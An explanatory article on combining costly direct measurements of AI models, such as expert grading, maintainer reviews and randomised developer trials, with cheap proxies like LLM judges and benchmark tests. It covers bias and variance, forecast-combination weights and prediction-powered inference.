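# Combining costly direct measurements with cheap proxies to forecast the properties of AI models

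## Direct measurements, proxies and the quantity being forecast

Some ways of evaluating an AI model are expensive, such as paying specialists to grade its answers, setting it software tasks that would take a skilled person days, and running trials in which people do their jobs with and without it. Cheaper methods include having a second model grade the answers, looking up scores on public benchmarks, and extrapolating from smaller models. These produce plenty of evidence, but it may be systematically biased, whereas the expensive evidence is closer to what the evaluator cares about but usually scarce. Survey statisticians began studying how to combine the two kinds of evidence in the 1930s. The question has returned in AI evaluation partly because direct measurement has become so expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that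 the still-incomplete work of timing humans on just two suites of AI tasks has taken several researcher-years.

The target is the quantity someone wants to estimate or forecast, such as the share of a model's answers that experts would accept. A direct measurement, or assay, is a costly procedure that measures the target itself or something as close to it as is practical. A proxy is a cheap indicator that correlates with the target but doesn't measure it directly. A composite is an estimate or forecast that uses at least one direct measurement and at least one proxy.

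### An assistant with two graders

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its assistant's answers experts would accept, and the true share, unknown to the company, is 50%. Experts grade a random 100 answers. An automated grader, a large language model instructed to mark each answer right or wrong, grades 10,000. It passes 90% of the answers experts would accept and 30% of those they would reject. (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses these error rates in an illustration.) The automated score will therefore be about 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, which is ten percentage points too high.

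Both scores also vary by chance, depending on which answers are sampled. The variance of a simple average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single grade and n is the number of grades. Its square root, the standard error, is 5 points for the experts and about half a point for the automated grader.

| | Experts, 100 answers | Automated grader, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over many repetitions | 50% | 60% |
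| Bias | 0 | +10 points |
| Standard error | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Mean squared error (points squared) | 25 | about 100 |
| Its square root | 5 points | 10 points |

Bias is the part of an estimate's error that remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Variance is the spread of the estimate around its own average, which shrinks with more data. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it counts both kinds of error. The automated score is ten times as precise as the experts' score but twice as far from the truth. Its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 61% and misses the right answer, and grading a million answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Twenty-five expert grades alone would be about as accurate as the 10,000 automated ones. *PI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026)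 calls an average of direct measurements "unbiased but imprecise" and an average of proxy measurements "precise but potentially biased".

A biased proxy can still be more accurate than a direct measurement. If the automated grader had been 2 points too high instead of 10, its typical error would have been about 2 points, compared with 5 for the experts, and its score would have been the better choice if only one could be used. In this example, the two would be about equally accurate if the grader's bias were close to 5 points, the experts' standard error.

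A grader's bias also depends on the true share being measured. With the same error rates, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an expected automated score of 30% plus 0.6 times the true share, which is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. If a later version of the assistant improved from 50% to 90%, the automated score would rise from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 points instead of 40. A forecaster who measured the ten-point bias on the old version and subtracted it from the new version's score would get 74%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

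Gaps larger than the one in the example occur in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses automated tests to decide whether a model's code change passes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the test results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three of the underlying projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge them. On average, scores based on the tests were about 24 points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 2.7. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

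Correlation, the remaining term, measures how closely two scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores any constant offset between them. The two graders in the example agree on 80% of answers and their grades correlate at about 0.61, but neither figure shows the ten-point difference. A grader that took one mark off every essay would correlate perfectly with the humans and be wrong every time. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a language model very consistently marked one set of essays about a point too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset between automated and human scores for this reason, citing earlier work in which high agreement hid differences in score.

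Detecting an offset requires items with both grades, sometimes many of them. In the essay-scoring study, the 95% interval for the average bias excluded zero after 20 essays in one setting, but only after 515 in another, where the bias was small relative to the scatter of individual errors.

A proxy's correlation with the direct measurement determines how much the proxy can help once a sample of direct measurements can correct its bias. This correlation varies considerably between tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a single automated judge's scores correlated with the average score from three human raters at 0.58 on image generation, 0.17 on writing outreach messages and 0.16 on inventing acronyms.

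### Three different problems

People speak of "combining" costly and cheap evidence in at least three situations. The data differ, and so do the assumptions.

The easiest case is a single model with some items that carry both grades. Suppose experts grade a random 100 of the 10,000 answers that the automated grader scored. The evaluator can then compare the two grades on each of those 100 answers. If the automated grader passed 61 and the experts passed 52, the evaluator subtracts nine percentage points from the automated pass rate on the full 10,000. This correction is now called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer stresses that the corrected mean is unbiased however bad the automated grades are, because the answers the experts see are chosen at random. The automated grader's quality affects only the precision.

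A forecaster often has no such sample, because the model is new and nobody has measured it directly yet. There may instead be a calibration set of earlier models that have both proxy scores and direct measurements. The forecaster can use these to estimate how the two are related, then apply that relationship to the new model's proxy score. The sample size is now the number of models, which tends to be small (METR's maintainers reviewed the work of five), and the new model is not a random draw from the old ones. In METR's data, for example, the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When the analysis included only models that were state of the art at release, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so METR treats it as weak evidence. A forecaster who subtracts the average gap from next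 year's test score assumes that the trend is noise, which may be right, but five models are too few to tell.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction within a single model's data. It separates estimating the average of the costly score, which is its goal, from regression, which predicts each item's costly score from the cheap ones. Regression methods usually aim for accuracy on individual items rather than an accurate average.

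A reader may have only two finished estimates, such as an expert score of 47% with a standard error of 5 points and an automated score of 60% with a standard error of half a point, and no grades for individual answers. The 13-point gap suggests a problem, but the reader cannot identify it without answers graded by both methods. Weighting each estimate by its precision is right when the two are independent and unbiased. Here it would give the automated score about 99% of the weight, so the combined estimate would keep almost all of that score's bias. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of combining unbiased estimates to minimise variance back at least to Bates and Granger (1969), and treats combining a biased estimate with an unbiased one as a distinct but related problem. To combine the two scores, the reader has to judge the size of the bias using information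 beyond the scores themselves.

### Neyman's double sampling

The one-model problem has the longest history. In April 1937, at a conference at the graduate school of the US Department of Agriculture, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman how to design a government survey of families. Asking about income was cheap, but finding out how families spent their money took long interviews. Friedman and Wilcox wanted to know how many families should get the cheap questions and how many should get the interview. Neyman had no answer that day, but he published one in 1938. His *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952) reprints it.

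His method, double sampling, has two steps. First, the surveyor measures the cheap variable on a large random sample of families, uses it to sort them into classes, and estimates the proportion of the population in each class. The surveyor then interviews a few families from each class about, for example, their spending on food, averages the answers within each class, and weights these averages by the estimated proportions. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) credits Neyman with introducing such designs and notes that the same situation is common in modern epidemiology, where researchers can test biomarkers in only some patients.

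Neyman showed that double sampling can give a less precise estimate than spending the whole budget on interviews. In his first numerical example, an interview costs four times as much as the cheap question, and double sampling has a variance nearly 6% higher. When an interview costs forty times as much, interviews alone have a variance more than 46% higher. He concluded that nobody can tell which method is better without some prior knowledge of the population.

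Modern uses of automated graders differ from Neyman's method, which uses income only to sort the families. Income is not treated as an estimate of a family's food bill, so an error in reported income makes the sorting less useful but does not shift the final average. An automated grade is on the same scale as the expert's and looks like a substitute for it, which makes it tempting to accept the uncorrected 60% in the example.

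### How direct is a direct measurement?

Neyman's formulas treat the spending an interviewer records as the family's true spending. According to Statistics Canada's *Sample survey theory and methods*, early theoretical research largely ignored measurement error, and survey statisticians began to study it seriously only around 1950. They then had to account for error introduced by interviewers, which can make up most of the total variance when there are few interviewers. To remove this source of error, the 1960 US Census introduced forms that people filled in themselves and returned by mail.

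Expert graders, like interviewers, can introduce a bias of their own, relative to what experts in general would say. Suppose a single strict expert grades all 100 answers in the example and accepts 8 points fewer than experts in general would. The standard error of 5 points does not reflect this bias, and having the same expert grade another 1,000 answers will not reduce it, though adding more experts might.

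METR measured this error by having its maintainers also review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them who had written the changes. The maintainers accepted only about 68%. On average they rated the same changes as 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about final details, which are partly a matter of taste. METR therefore divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This in effect assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones, and never accept bad ones. The assumption is reasonable, but without the adjustment the average gap between tests and maintainers is about 35 points instead of 24, so nearly a third of the automated grader's apparent bias depends on how one handles the maintainers' errors.

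Lee and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that human graders agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and by defining the true score as the human one. This works for many purposes, but less well for subjective tasks such as those in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, which treats agreement among the human raters as the practical ceiling for an automated judge. On such tasks, a low correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings may mean that the judge is poor, or that the raters agree too little with each other for any judge to match them.

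METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Measuring it takes many agent runs and many hours of human work, and it looks like the direct measurement when compared with a benchmark index. But people mostly want it as a guide to how useful a model would be at work. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure complains that people often misread it, for example as the length of time an AI can work independently. The LessWrong commenter argues that speedup matters more than time horizon for downstream effects.

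Speedup can be measured directly, but this is the most expensive measurement discussed here. As the programmer Simon Willison reported, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers took from their own projects, and the tasks took 19% longer with early-2025 tools. Leading models could at that time resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so few people would have predicted a slowdown from the benchmark. However, the selection of developers and tasks can bias such trials. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment. Recruiting more developers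 in the same way would not remove this bias.

Whether a measurement is direct depends on the target. Running the tests is a direct measurement of whether a code change passes them. If the target is whether maintainers would merge the change, the tests become a proxy and the maintainers' review is direct. If the target is the time that the model saves a developer, the review is also a proxy, and a randomised trial is about as direct a measurement as possible. Bias also depends on the target. METR's 24 points are the bias of the tests relative to what maintainers would merge on a first submission. METR does not present them as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. In a forecast of what the same agents could achieve with a round or two of comments,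 the maintainers' verdicts would also be a proxy, and probably one that is too low.

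## Weighting two noisy estimates of the same quantity

An evaluator with two estimates of the same target can combine them instead of keeping only the better one. John Bates and Clive Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), thought that most statisticians and businessmen kept only the better forecast, and that this was unwise because the rejected forecast usually draws on something the other misses. They started from a 1963 paper by Barnard that compared two forecasting methods. Granger recalls in *Combining Forecasts* (1989) that a simple average of the two beat both, so he and Bates asked whether a weighted average would do better still. They tried this on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, setting the weights from each method's past errors, and found that the combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original.

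This method assumes that both estimates are unbiased, which is rarely true of a proxy. The unbiased case is still worth working through first, because even an unbiased proxy can be useless, and a badly weighted composite can be worse than the direct measurement alone.

### Deriving the weights

Let y₁ and y₂ be the two estimates, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and let r be the correlation between their errors. r measures whether the two estimates tend to miss the truth in the same direction, which is different from the correlation between two graders' marks on the same answers. If experts and an automated grader mark separate random samples of answers, the sampling errors in their averages are independent (r = 0), however closely the two would agree on any single answer.

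The composite is w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂. The weights add to one so that the composite is unbiased whenever both estimates are. Its variance is

V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁s₂.

The first two terms are the separate contributions of the two estimates, and the last is the contribution of the error they share. Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives

2w·s₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)r·s₁s₂ = 0,

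and collecting the terms in w gives the best weight on the first estimate:

w* = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

The denominator, D, is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Putting w* back into the formula gives a minimum variance of s₁²s₂²(1 − r²)/D. Any other weight w adds D(w − w*)² to that minimum, so the variance increases only slightly for small errors in the weight but much more for large ones.

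When the errors are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to weighting each estimate by one over its variance. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general version for any number of estimates, which requires the variance of each forecast's error and the covariance of each pair of errors.

### A direct measurement and a proxy with twice the error

Suppose the direct measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point and the proxy 2 points. The direct measurement alone has a variance of 1, so each row below improves on it only if the variance is less than 1.

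| Error correlation r | Best weight on the direct measurement | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

If the errors are independent and the proxy has four times the variance of the direct measurement, the proxy gets a quarter of the direct measurement's weight. Combining the two lowers the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.8. If the direct measurement is an average of 100 expert grades, adding the proxy reduces the variance as much as adding 25 more grades would.

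At r = 0.5 the proxy adds nothing. This happens, for example, when the second estimate is the experts' average over 25 of the same 100 answers. Its standard deviation is twice that of the full average and the two errors correlate at exactly 0.5. It adds nothing because the full average already includes those 25 grades. In general, a second estimate adds nothing when r equals s₁/s₂, the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, because its error is then the direct measurement's error plus uncorrelated noise. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, notes that this is the only case in which the optimal weights bring no improvement. This correlation is lower for noisier proxies, and is 0.2 when the proxy's standard deviation is five times the direct measurement's.

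At r = 0.8 the proxy's weight is −0.33. It is negative because, with these numbers, when the direct measurement is 1 point too high, the proxy is on average 1.6 points too high. If the proxy is above the direct measurement, both are probably too high, so the evaluator should set the estimate below the direct measurement. For example, if the direct measurement is 50% and the proxy 53%, the composite is 49%. The composite's variance is 0.8, the same as with independent errors.

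Wallis reworks an example of Granger's in which a negative weight has a natural meaning. Two analysts each combine the same public information with their own private information. Adding their forecasts counts the public information twice, so the best combination is the sum minus a forecast based on the public information alone, which gives weights of 1, 1 and −1. Prediction-powered inference also adds two estimates and subtracts a third, the automated average on the labelled sample.

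The last column of the table shows that a composite can be less precise than the better estimate alone. If the errors are independent, an equal average of the two estimates has a variance of 1.25, which is 25% higher than that of the direct measurement. With independent errors, an equal average is more precise than the direct measurement only if the proxy's standard deviation is less than about 1.73 times the direct measurement's.

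### What the argument for these weights assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. Both estimates are unbiased.
2. The evaluator knows the variance of each.
3. The evaluator knows the correlation between their errors.

If all three premises hold, no other weights that add to one give a smaller mean squared error. This follows from algebra, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true of a direct measurement and a proxy.

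Bias is the most serious problem. In the example with independent errors, a proxy that is b points too high adds 0.04b² to the composite's mean squared error, so the composite is worse than the direct measurement alone once b exceeds about 2.2 points. Bias does more damage when the proxy has a small standard error, as the automated grader did.

A forecaster can remove a stable bias with enough past cases. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) describes a method from Granger and Ramanathan (1984), who regressed past outcomes on past forecasts and included a constant term to correct for the average error. This works only if the new case has the same bias as the old ones, which isn't true of the automated grader's scores for the improved assistant. A bias of unknown size is harder to handle because the forecaster can't use past cases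 to remove it.

The variance of a direct measurement is often easy to calculate, since it depends mainly on the number of items and the spread of their scores. The variance of a proxy is harder to calculate, because the standard error reported with an automated score usually covers only the sampling of answers. If the direct measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and the evaluator believes the proxy's is 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the proxy's standard deviation is really 3, the composite has a variance of 1, the same as the direct measurement alone. If the proxy's standard deviation is really 4, the composite's variance is 1.28, which is worse than the direct measurement alone.

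The correlation r is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator never learns the true share of an assistant's answers that experts would accept. Economic forecasters rarely have this problem, since statistical agencies eventually publish a figure for output growth that they can use to calculate each forecast's error. The evaluator sees only the differences between the direct measurements and the proxy scores, and the variance of those differences is s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂. Even if s₁ is known, this single equation has two unknowns, s₂ and r.

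Suppose the differences between the proxy and the direct measurement have a variance of 5, and the direct measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 2 and independent errors, its best weight is 0.2. But the proxy could also have a standard deviation of 2.56 and an error correlation of 0.5, which would make its best weight slightly negative. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart by collecting more data of the same kind, and has to rely on how the measurements were made. For example, if both graders marked the same answers, their errors may be correlated because an unusually easy sample would raise both scores.

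Guessing r too low or too high increases the variance of the combined estimate. An evaluator who assumes independent errors when r is 0.8 gets a variance of 1.31, as the table shows. Assuming r = 0.8 when the errors are independent gives the proxy a negative weight and results in a variance of 2.22.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists usually estimate the weights from past errors, and the results have often been disappointing. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a literature of more than 200 items and asked why the simple average did so well. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this the forecast combination puzzle, which is that simple averages so often beat weights that are optimal in theory. They forecast growth in each country using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per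 country. The forecasts from individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple model that used only past growth, but combinations of them often did better than that model. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to how well each forecast had recently performed.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. Weights estimated from a limited record will differ from the optimal ones. If the optimal weights are close to equal, a simple average loses very little accuracy and avoids the estimation error. Smith and Wallis supported this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson, where they judged the simple average's advantage too small to matter in practice. They also recommend ignoring the correlations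 between forecast errors when estimating weights, because estimating those correlations makes the weights less stable.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives the mathematics behind this explanation. An estimated weight is random, whereas the usual derivation treats w as fixed. If the weight is independent of the two estimates, its randomness increases the composite's variance by the variance of w multiplied by D, the variance of the difference between the estimates. In the example with independent errors, D is 5, so a weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the variance, which cancels the entire gain from using the proxy. If the weight is correlated with the estimates, which is likely when the same data produce both, the composite can also be biased even though neither estimate is.

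Their simulation combined two forecasts of the next value of a random series, one based on the latest value and the other on the value before it, with 30 observations for estimating the weight. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights. When one was much more accurate, the estimated weights did up to about 15% better. But the paper's formulas imply that in the most favourable case, the better forecast alone would have had a variance of about 2.32, compared with 2.28 for the estimated weights and 2.71 for equal weights, so discarding the worse forecast would have achieved nearly all of the improvement.

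*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) points out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from optimal weights are small. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Elliott found that most forecasters of US output had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors. Only one of 1,229 pairs had a negative correlation. If three forecasts have equal error variances, and neither the correlations nor the optimal weights are negative, the loss from an equal average is at most 11% above the optimum. Estimating the weights raises the loss by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasts and T the number of past cases. For three forecasts, even when the equal average is the full 11% above the optimum, estimated weights need about 18 past quarters to match it.

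The survey data fit this account fairly well. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated the weights on the first two-thirds of each record and tested them on the rest. The simple average beat the estimated weights in about 64% of the groups. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) required more than 40 shared quarters, and the simple average then did better only about half the time. The two analyses cover different years, so the longer records may not be the only reason for the change.

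The simple average's record has other possible explanations. Stock and Watson thought their result was hard to reconcile with a stable environment. If the best weights change over time, a regression on past data estimates their average instead of the weights needed now, and more data doesn't fix this. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same underlying models, the variability in those models can hide even large differences due to the weights. If so, many comparisons between weighting schemes can't detect which is better, and the simple average's record is partly a failure to find differences.

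### When one source is known to be much more accurate

A careful direct measurement and a rough proxy differ more in accuracy than the survey forecasters in Elliott's data did, so estimating the weight is more likely to help. Using a weight w instead of the optimal w* adds D(w − w*)² to the variance. An estimated weight that is right on average therefore beats a simple average if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance from w* to 0.5. When the sources are equally accurate, that distance is zero, and estimating the weight can only increase the variance. In the example with independent errors, w* is 0.8, so the distance is 0.3 and even a rough estimate of the weight should do better than a simple average.

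Elliott's approximation shows roughly how much data this takes. If two sources have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, equal weights are less than 1% worse than the optimum, and estimated weights need about 110 past cases to outperform equal weights. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, they need two or three. The approximation is optimistic, especially for so few cases, but the difference between the two examples is large enough that the economists' preference for equal weights shouldn't be carried over to this case.

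The evaluator could also use the direct measurement alone. Combining the estimates with an estimated weight beats this only if the weight's standard deviation is smaller than the distance from w* to 1, which is 0.2 in the example. By the same approximation, this takes more than four past cases if the errors are independent and more than 15 if they correlate at 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of past cases is enough, because there is nothing to gain from combining the estimates. For comparison, METR's study of tests and maintainers' decisions covered five models. For larger groups of forecasts with equal variances and positively correlated errors, Elliott and Liao similarly find that in the cases where averaging all the forecasts does worst, the best combination discards some and averages the rest.

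Evaluators often don't need to estimate the weight from past errors. If they know from the design of the measurements that the proxy has about twice the direct measurement's error, and that the errors are independent, any fixed weight on the direct measurement between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as the direct measurement alone. A weight of 0.7 or 0.9 gives 0.85 times the direct measurement's variance, close to the minimum of 0.8 times. A reasonable guess made in advance is therefore likely to work better than a weight fitted to a handful of earlier models.

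Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore correlations is riskier here than in economics. When two sources are equally accurate, the correlation between their errors cancels out of the formula and the best weight is one half, so ignoring it does no harm. But if the errors have standard deviations of 1 for the direct measurement and 2 for the proxy, ignoring the correlation gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the composite is worse than the direct measurement alone if the true correlation exceeds about 0.31. An evaluator who suspects a correlation that high, and can't measure it, should probably leave the proxy out.

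## Correcting a cheap score with a small sample of direct measurements

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the proxy's bias on a random sample of items that have both a proxy score and a direct measurement, whereas an evaluator who has only two final estimates must guess the bias.

### The correction, step by step

In the earlier example, the true share is 50% and the automated grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Suppose the 100 answers that both the experts and the grader marked, out of 10,000, turn out like this:

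| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 47 | 14 | 61 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 34 | 39 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

PPI then takes three steps:

1. Average the automated grades on the N = 9,900 answers the experts didn't see. Suppose this gives 60%.
2. On the n = 100 labelled answers, subtract the average automated grade from the average expert grade. This gives 52% − 61% = −9 points.
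3. Add the two results, which gives 51%.

The estimate is F̄(N) + [Ȳ(n) − F̄(n)], where Y is the expert grade, F is the automated grade and a bar denotes an average over the set in parentheses. Both sets of answers are random draws from the same pool, so F̄(N) and F̄(n) have the same expected value and cancel on average. The expected value of the estimate is therefore that of Ȳ(n), which is the true share. This requires the labelled answers to be a random sample. If the experts had graded only answers that users complained about, the automated grader's average error could be different on those answers than on the rest.

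The same formula can be written as Ȳ(n) + [F̄(N) − F̄(n)], which shows more clearly what the proxy contributes. The estimate starts from the experts' 52% and adjusts for chance differences between the labelled answers and the rest. The automated grader passed 61% of the labelled answers and 60% of the others, so the labelled answers were probably slightly easier than average, and the estimate falls by one percentage point to 51%.

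Moving the estimate by the full difference overcorrects if the automated grades are noisy. The variance of the PPI estimate is roughly the variance of Y − F divided by n. When the two kinds of grade have equal variance, PPI has a lower variance than the experts' average alone only if the correlation between the grades exceeds 0.5. If the grader tossed a coin for each answer, the correlation would be zero and PPI would have twice the variance of the experts' average.

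PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ, so the estimate becomes Ȳ(n) + λ[F̄(N) − F̄(n)]. A weight of 0 gives the experts' average and a weight of 1 gives PPI. This is a weighted average of two unbiased estimates, as in Bates and Granger's method. For a fixed λ its variance is

V(λ) = σ²(Y)/n − 2λc/n + λ²σ²(F)(1/n + 1/N),

where c is the covariance between the two grades on the same answer. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight,

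λ* = c / [(1 + n/N)σ²(F)].

When N is much larger than n, this is the slope from regressing expert grades on automated grades. In the table above, c is 0.47 − 0.52 × 0.61 = 0.153 and σ²(F) is about 0.24, so the estimated weight is about 0.64 and the PPI++ estimate is 51.4%.

The standard errors below use the grader's true error rates. The last column is the effective sample size, the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without the proxy.

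| | Estimate from this sample | Bias | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 52% | 0 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| Automated grader alone | 60% | +10 points | 0.5 points | – |
| PPI | 51% | 0 | 4.4 points | 130 |
| PPI++ | 51.4% | close to 0 | 4.0 points | 159 |

The correction removes the ten-point bias, but also most of the automated grader's apparent precision. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 0.5 for the grader and 5 for the experts.

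### How many expert grades a proxy is worth

From here on, r is the correlation between the expert grade and the automated grade on the same item. It is different from the correlation between the errors of two finished estimates, which was a reason to give the proxy less weight. By definition c²/σ²(F) = r²σ²(Y), so putting λ* into the variance formula with a very large N gives

V = (1 − r²)σ²(Y)/n.

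The proxy multiplies the variance by 1 − r², and the effective sample size is n/(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Variance compared with direct measurements alone | 100 direct measurements are worth | Direct measurements saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 526 | 81% |

Because the correlation is squared, a proxy with a correlation of 0.7 saves about half the direct measurements, but one with a correlation of 0.3 saves less than a tenth. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, and neither does the proxy's scale, so a proxy scored from 0 to 1 can help estimate a property scored from 0 to 100.

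Adding more proxy scores soon brings little benefit. In the example, having the grader mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 3.97 to 3.95 points. But the share of direct measurements saved is r²N/(N + n), so if only 100 other answers had automated grades, the saving would be about half as large.

When both scores are binary (right or wrong), no unbiased method using the same random samples has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. To improve on PPI, a method must use additional information, sample the items differently or accept some bias.

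The formulas are much older than the name PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Survey statisticians call PPI the difference estimator, as Mozer points out, and PPI++ the generalised regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s. In simulation research, the bracketed term is called a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that is correlated with the error one wants to reduce. Chaganty and colleagues applied essentially the same method to language generation in 2018. According to Dorner and colleagues, it improved data efficiency by only about 10%, because the automatic scores of the time were poor.

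### Whether a proxy can make the estimate worse

With the best weight, PPI++ is never less precise than the direct measurements alone, because a useless proxy gets a weight of zero. The paper that introduced PPI++ claimed that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". But the evaluator has to estimate the best weight, which depends on the covariance between the proxy and the direct measurements, and that covariance has to be estimated from the labelled sample. Mani and colleagues question why a sample too small to estimate the mean reliably should be trusted to assess the proxy.

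They calculate the exact variance for finite samples, assuming a practically unlimited supply of proxy scores. If both scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the variance compared with direct measurements alone is

[n − (n − 2)r²] / (n − 1).

This is below 1 only if the correlation r exceeds 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value, a threshold of 0.24 with 20 labelled items and 0.14 with 50. The claim that a proxy never makes the estimate worse is true only in the limit of large samples.

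The judge of outreach messages in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* has a correlation of 0.17. By the Gaussian formula, it would start to help only at 37 labelled items, and even with thousands it would save less than 3% of the human ratings.

However, using a proxy below the threshold does little harm. With n labelled items, a completely uninformative proxy raises the variance by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of about 5% when n is 20. An evaluator who uses a poor proxy therefore loses little besides effort, provided the reported uncertainty is right.

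The Gaussian rule can be too optimistic for other kinds of data. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on a dataset with predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The predictions correlated with the true labels at 0.81, for which the Gaussian threshold is only four labelled items. PPI++ needed about ten to improve on the labels alone. Their general result is that the correction does harm if the expected squared error in the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance itself. (This result applies to the version that splits the sample, described below.)

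### Why reusing the labelled sample makes intervals too narrow

PPI++ normally uses the labelled sample twice, first to choose the weight that minimizes the estimated variance in that sample, and then to calculate the estimate and its standard error. The usual standard error formula assumes that the weight was fixed in advance.

For example, a grader that marks at random has zero true correlation with the experts, but in a sample of 20 the observed correlation will be a little above or below zero by chance. The reported variance is the experts' variance multiplied by one minus the square of the observed correlation, so any chance correlation lowers it. For Gaussian data, the reported variance is on average about 5% lower than with the experts alone, while the true variance is about 5% higher, so the interval gets narrower even though the estimate is worse.

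The effect can be larger with a good proxy. In the AlphaFold experiment with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports simulations in which two systems were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have declared a difference 5% of the time. With 20 labelled items and 800 others, the standard prediction-powered test declared one 7–9% of the time at a correlation of 0.3, and 10–12% of the time at 0.7. When the test used the true variances and covariance, the rate fell to between 4% and 5%, so most of the problem comes from estimating these quantities on a small sample.

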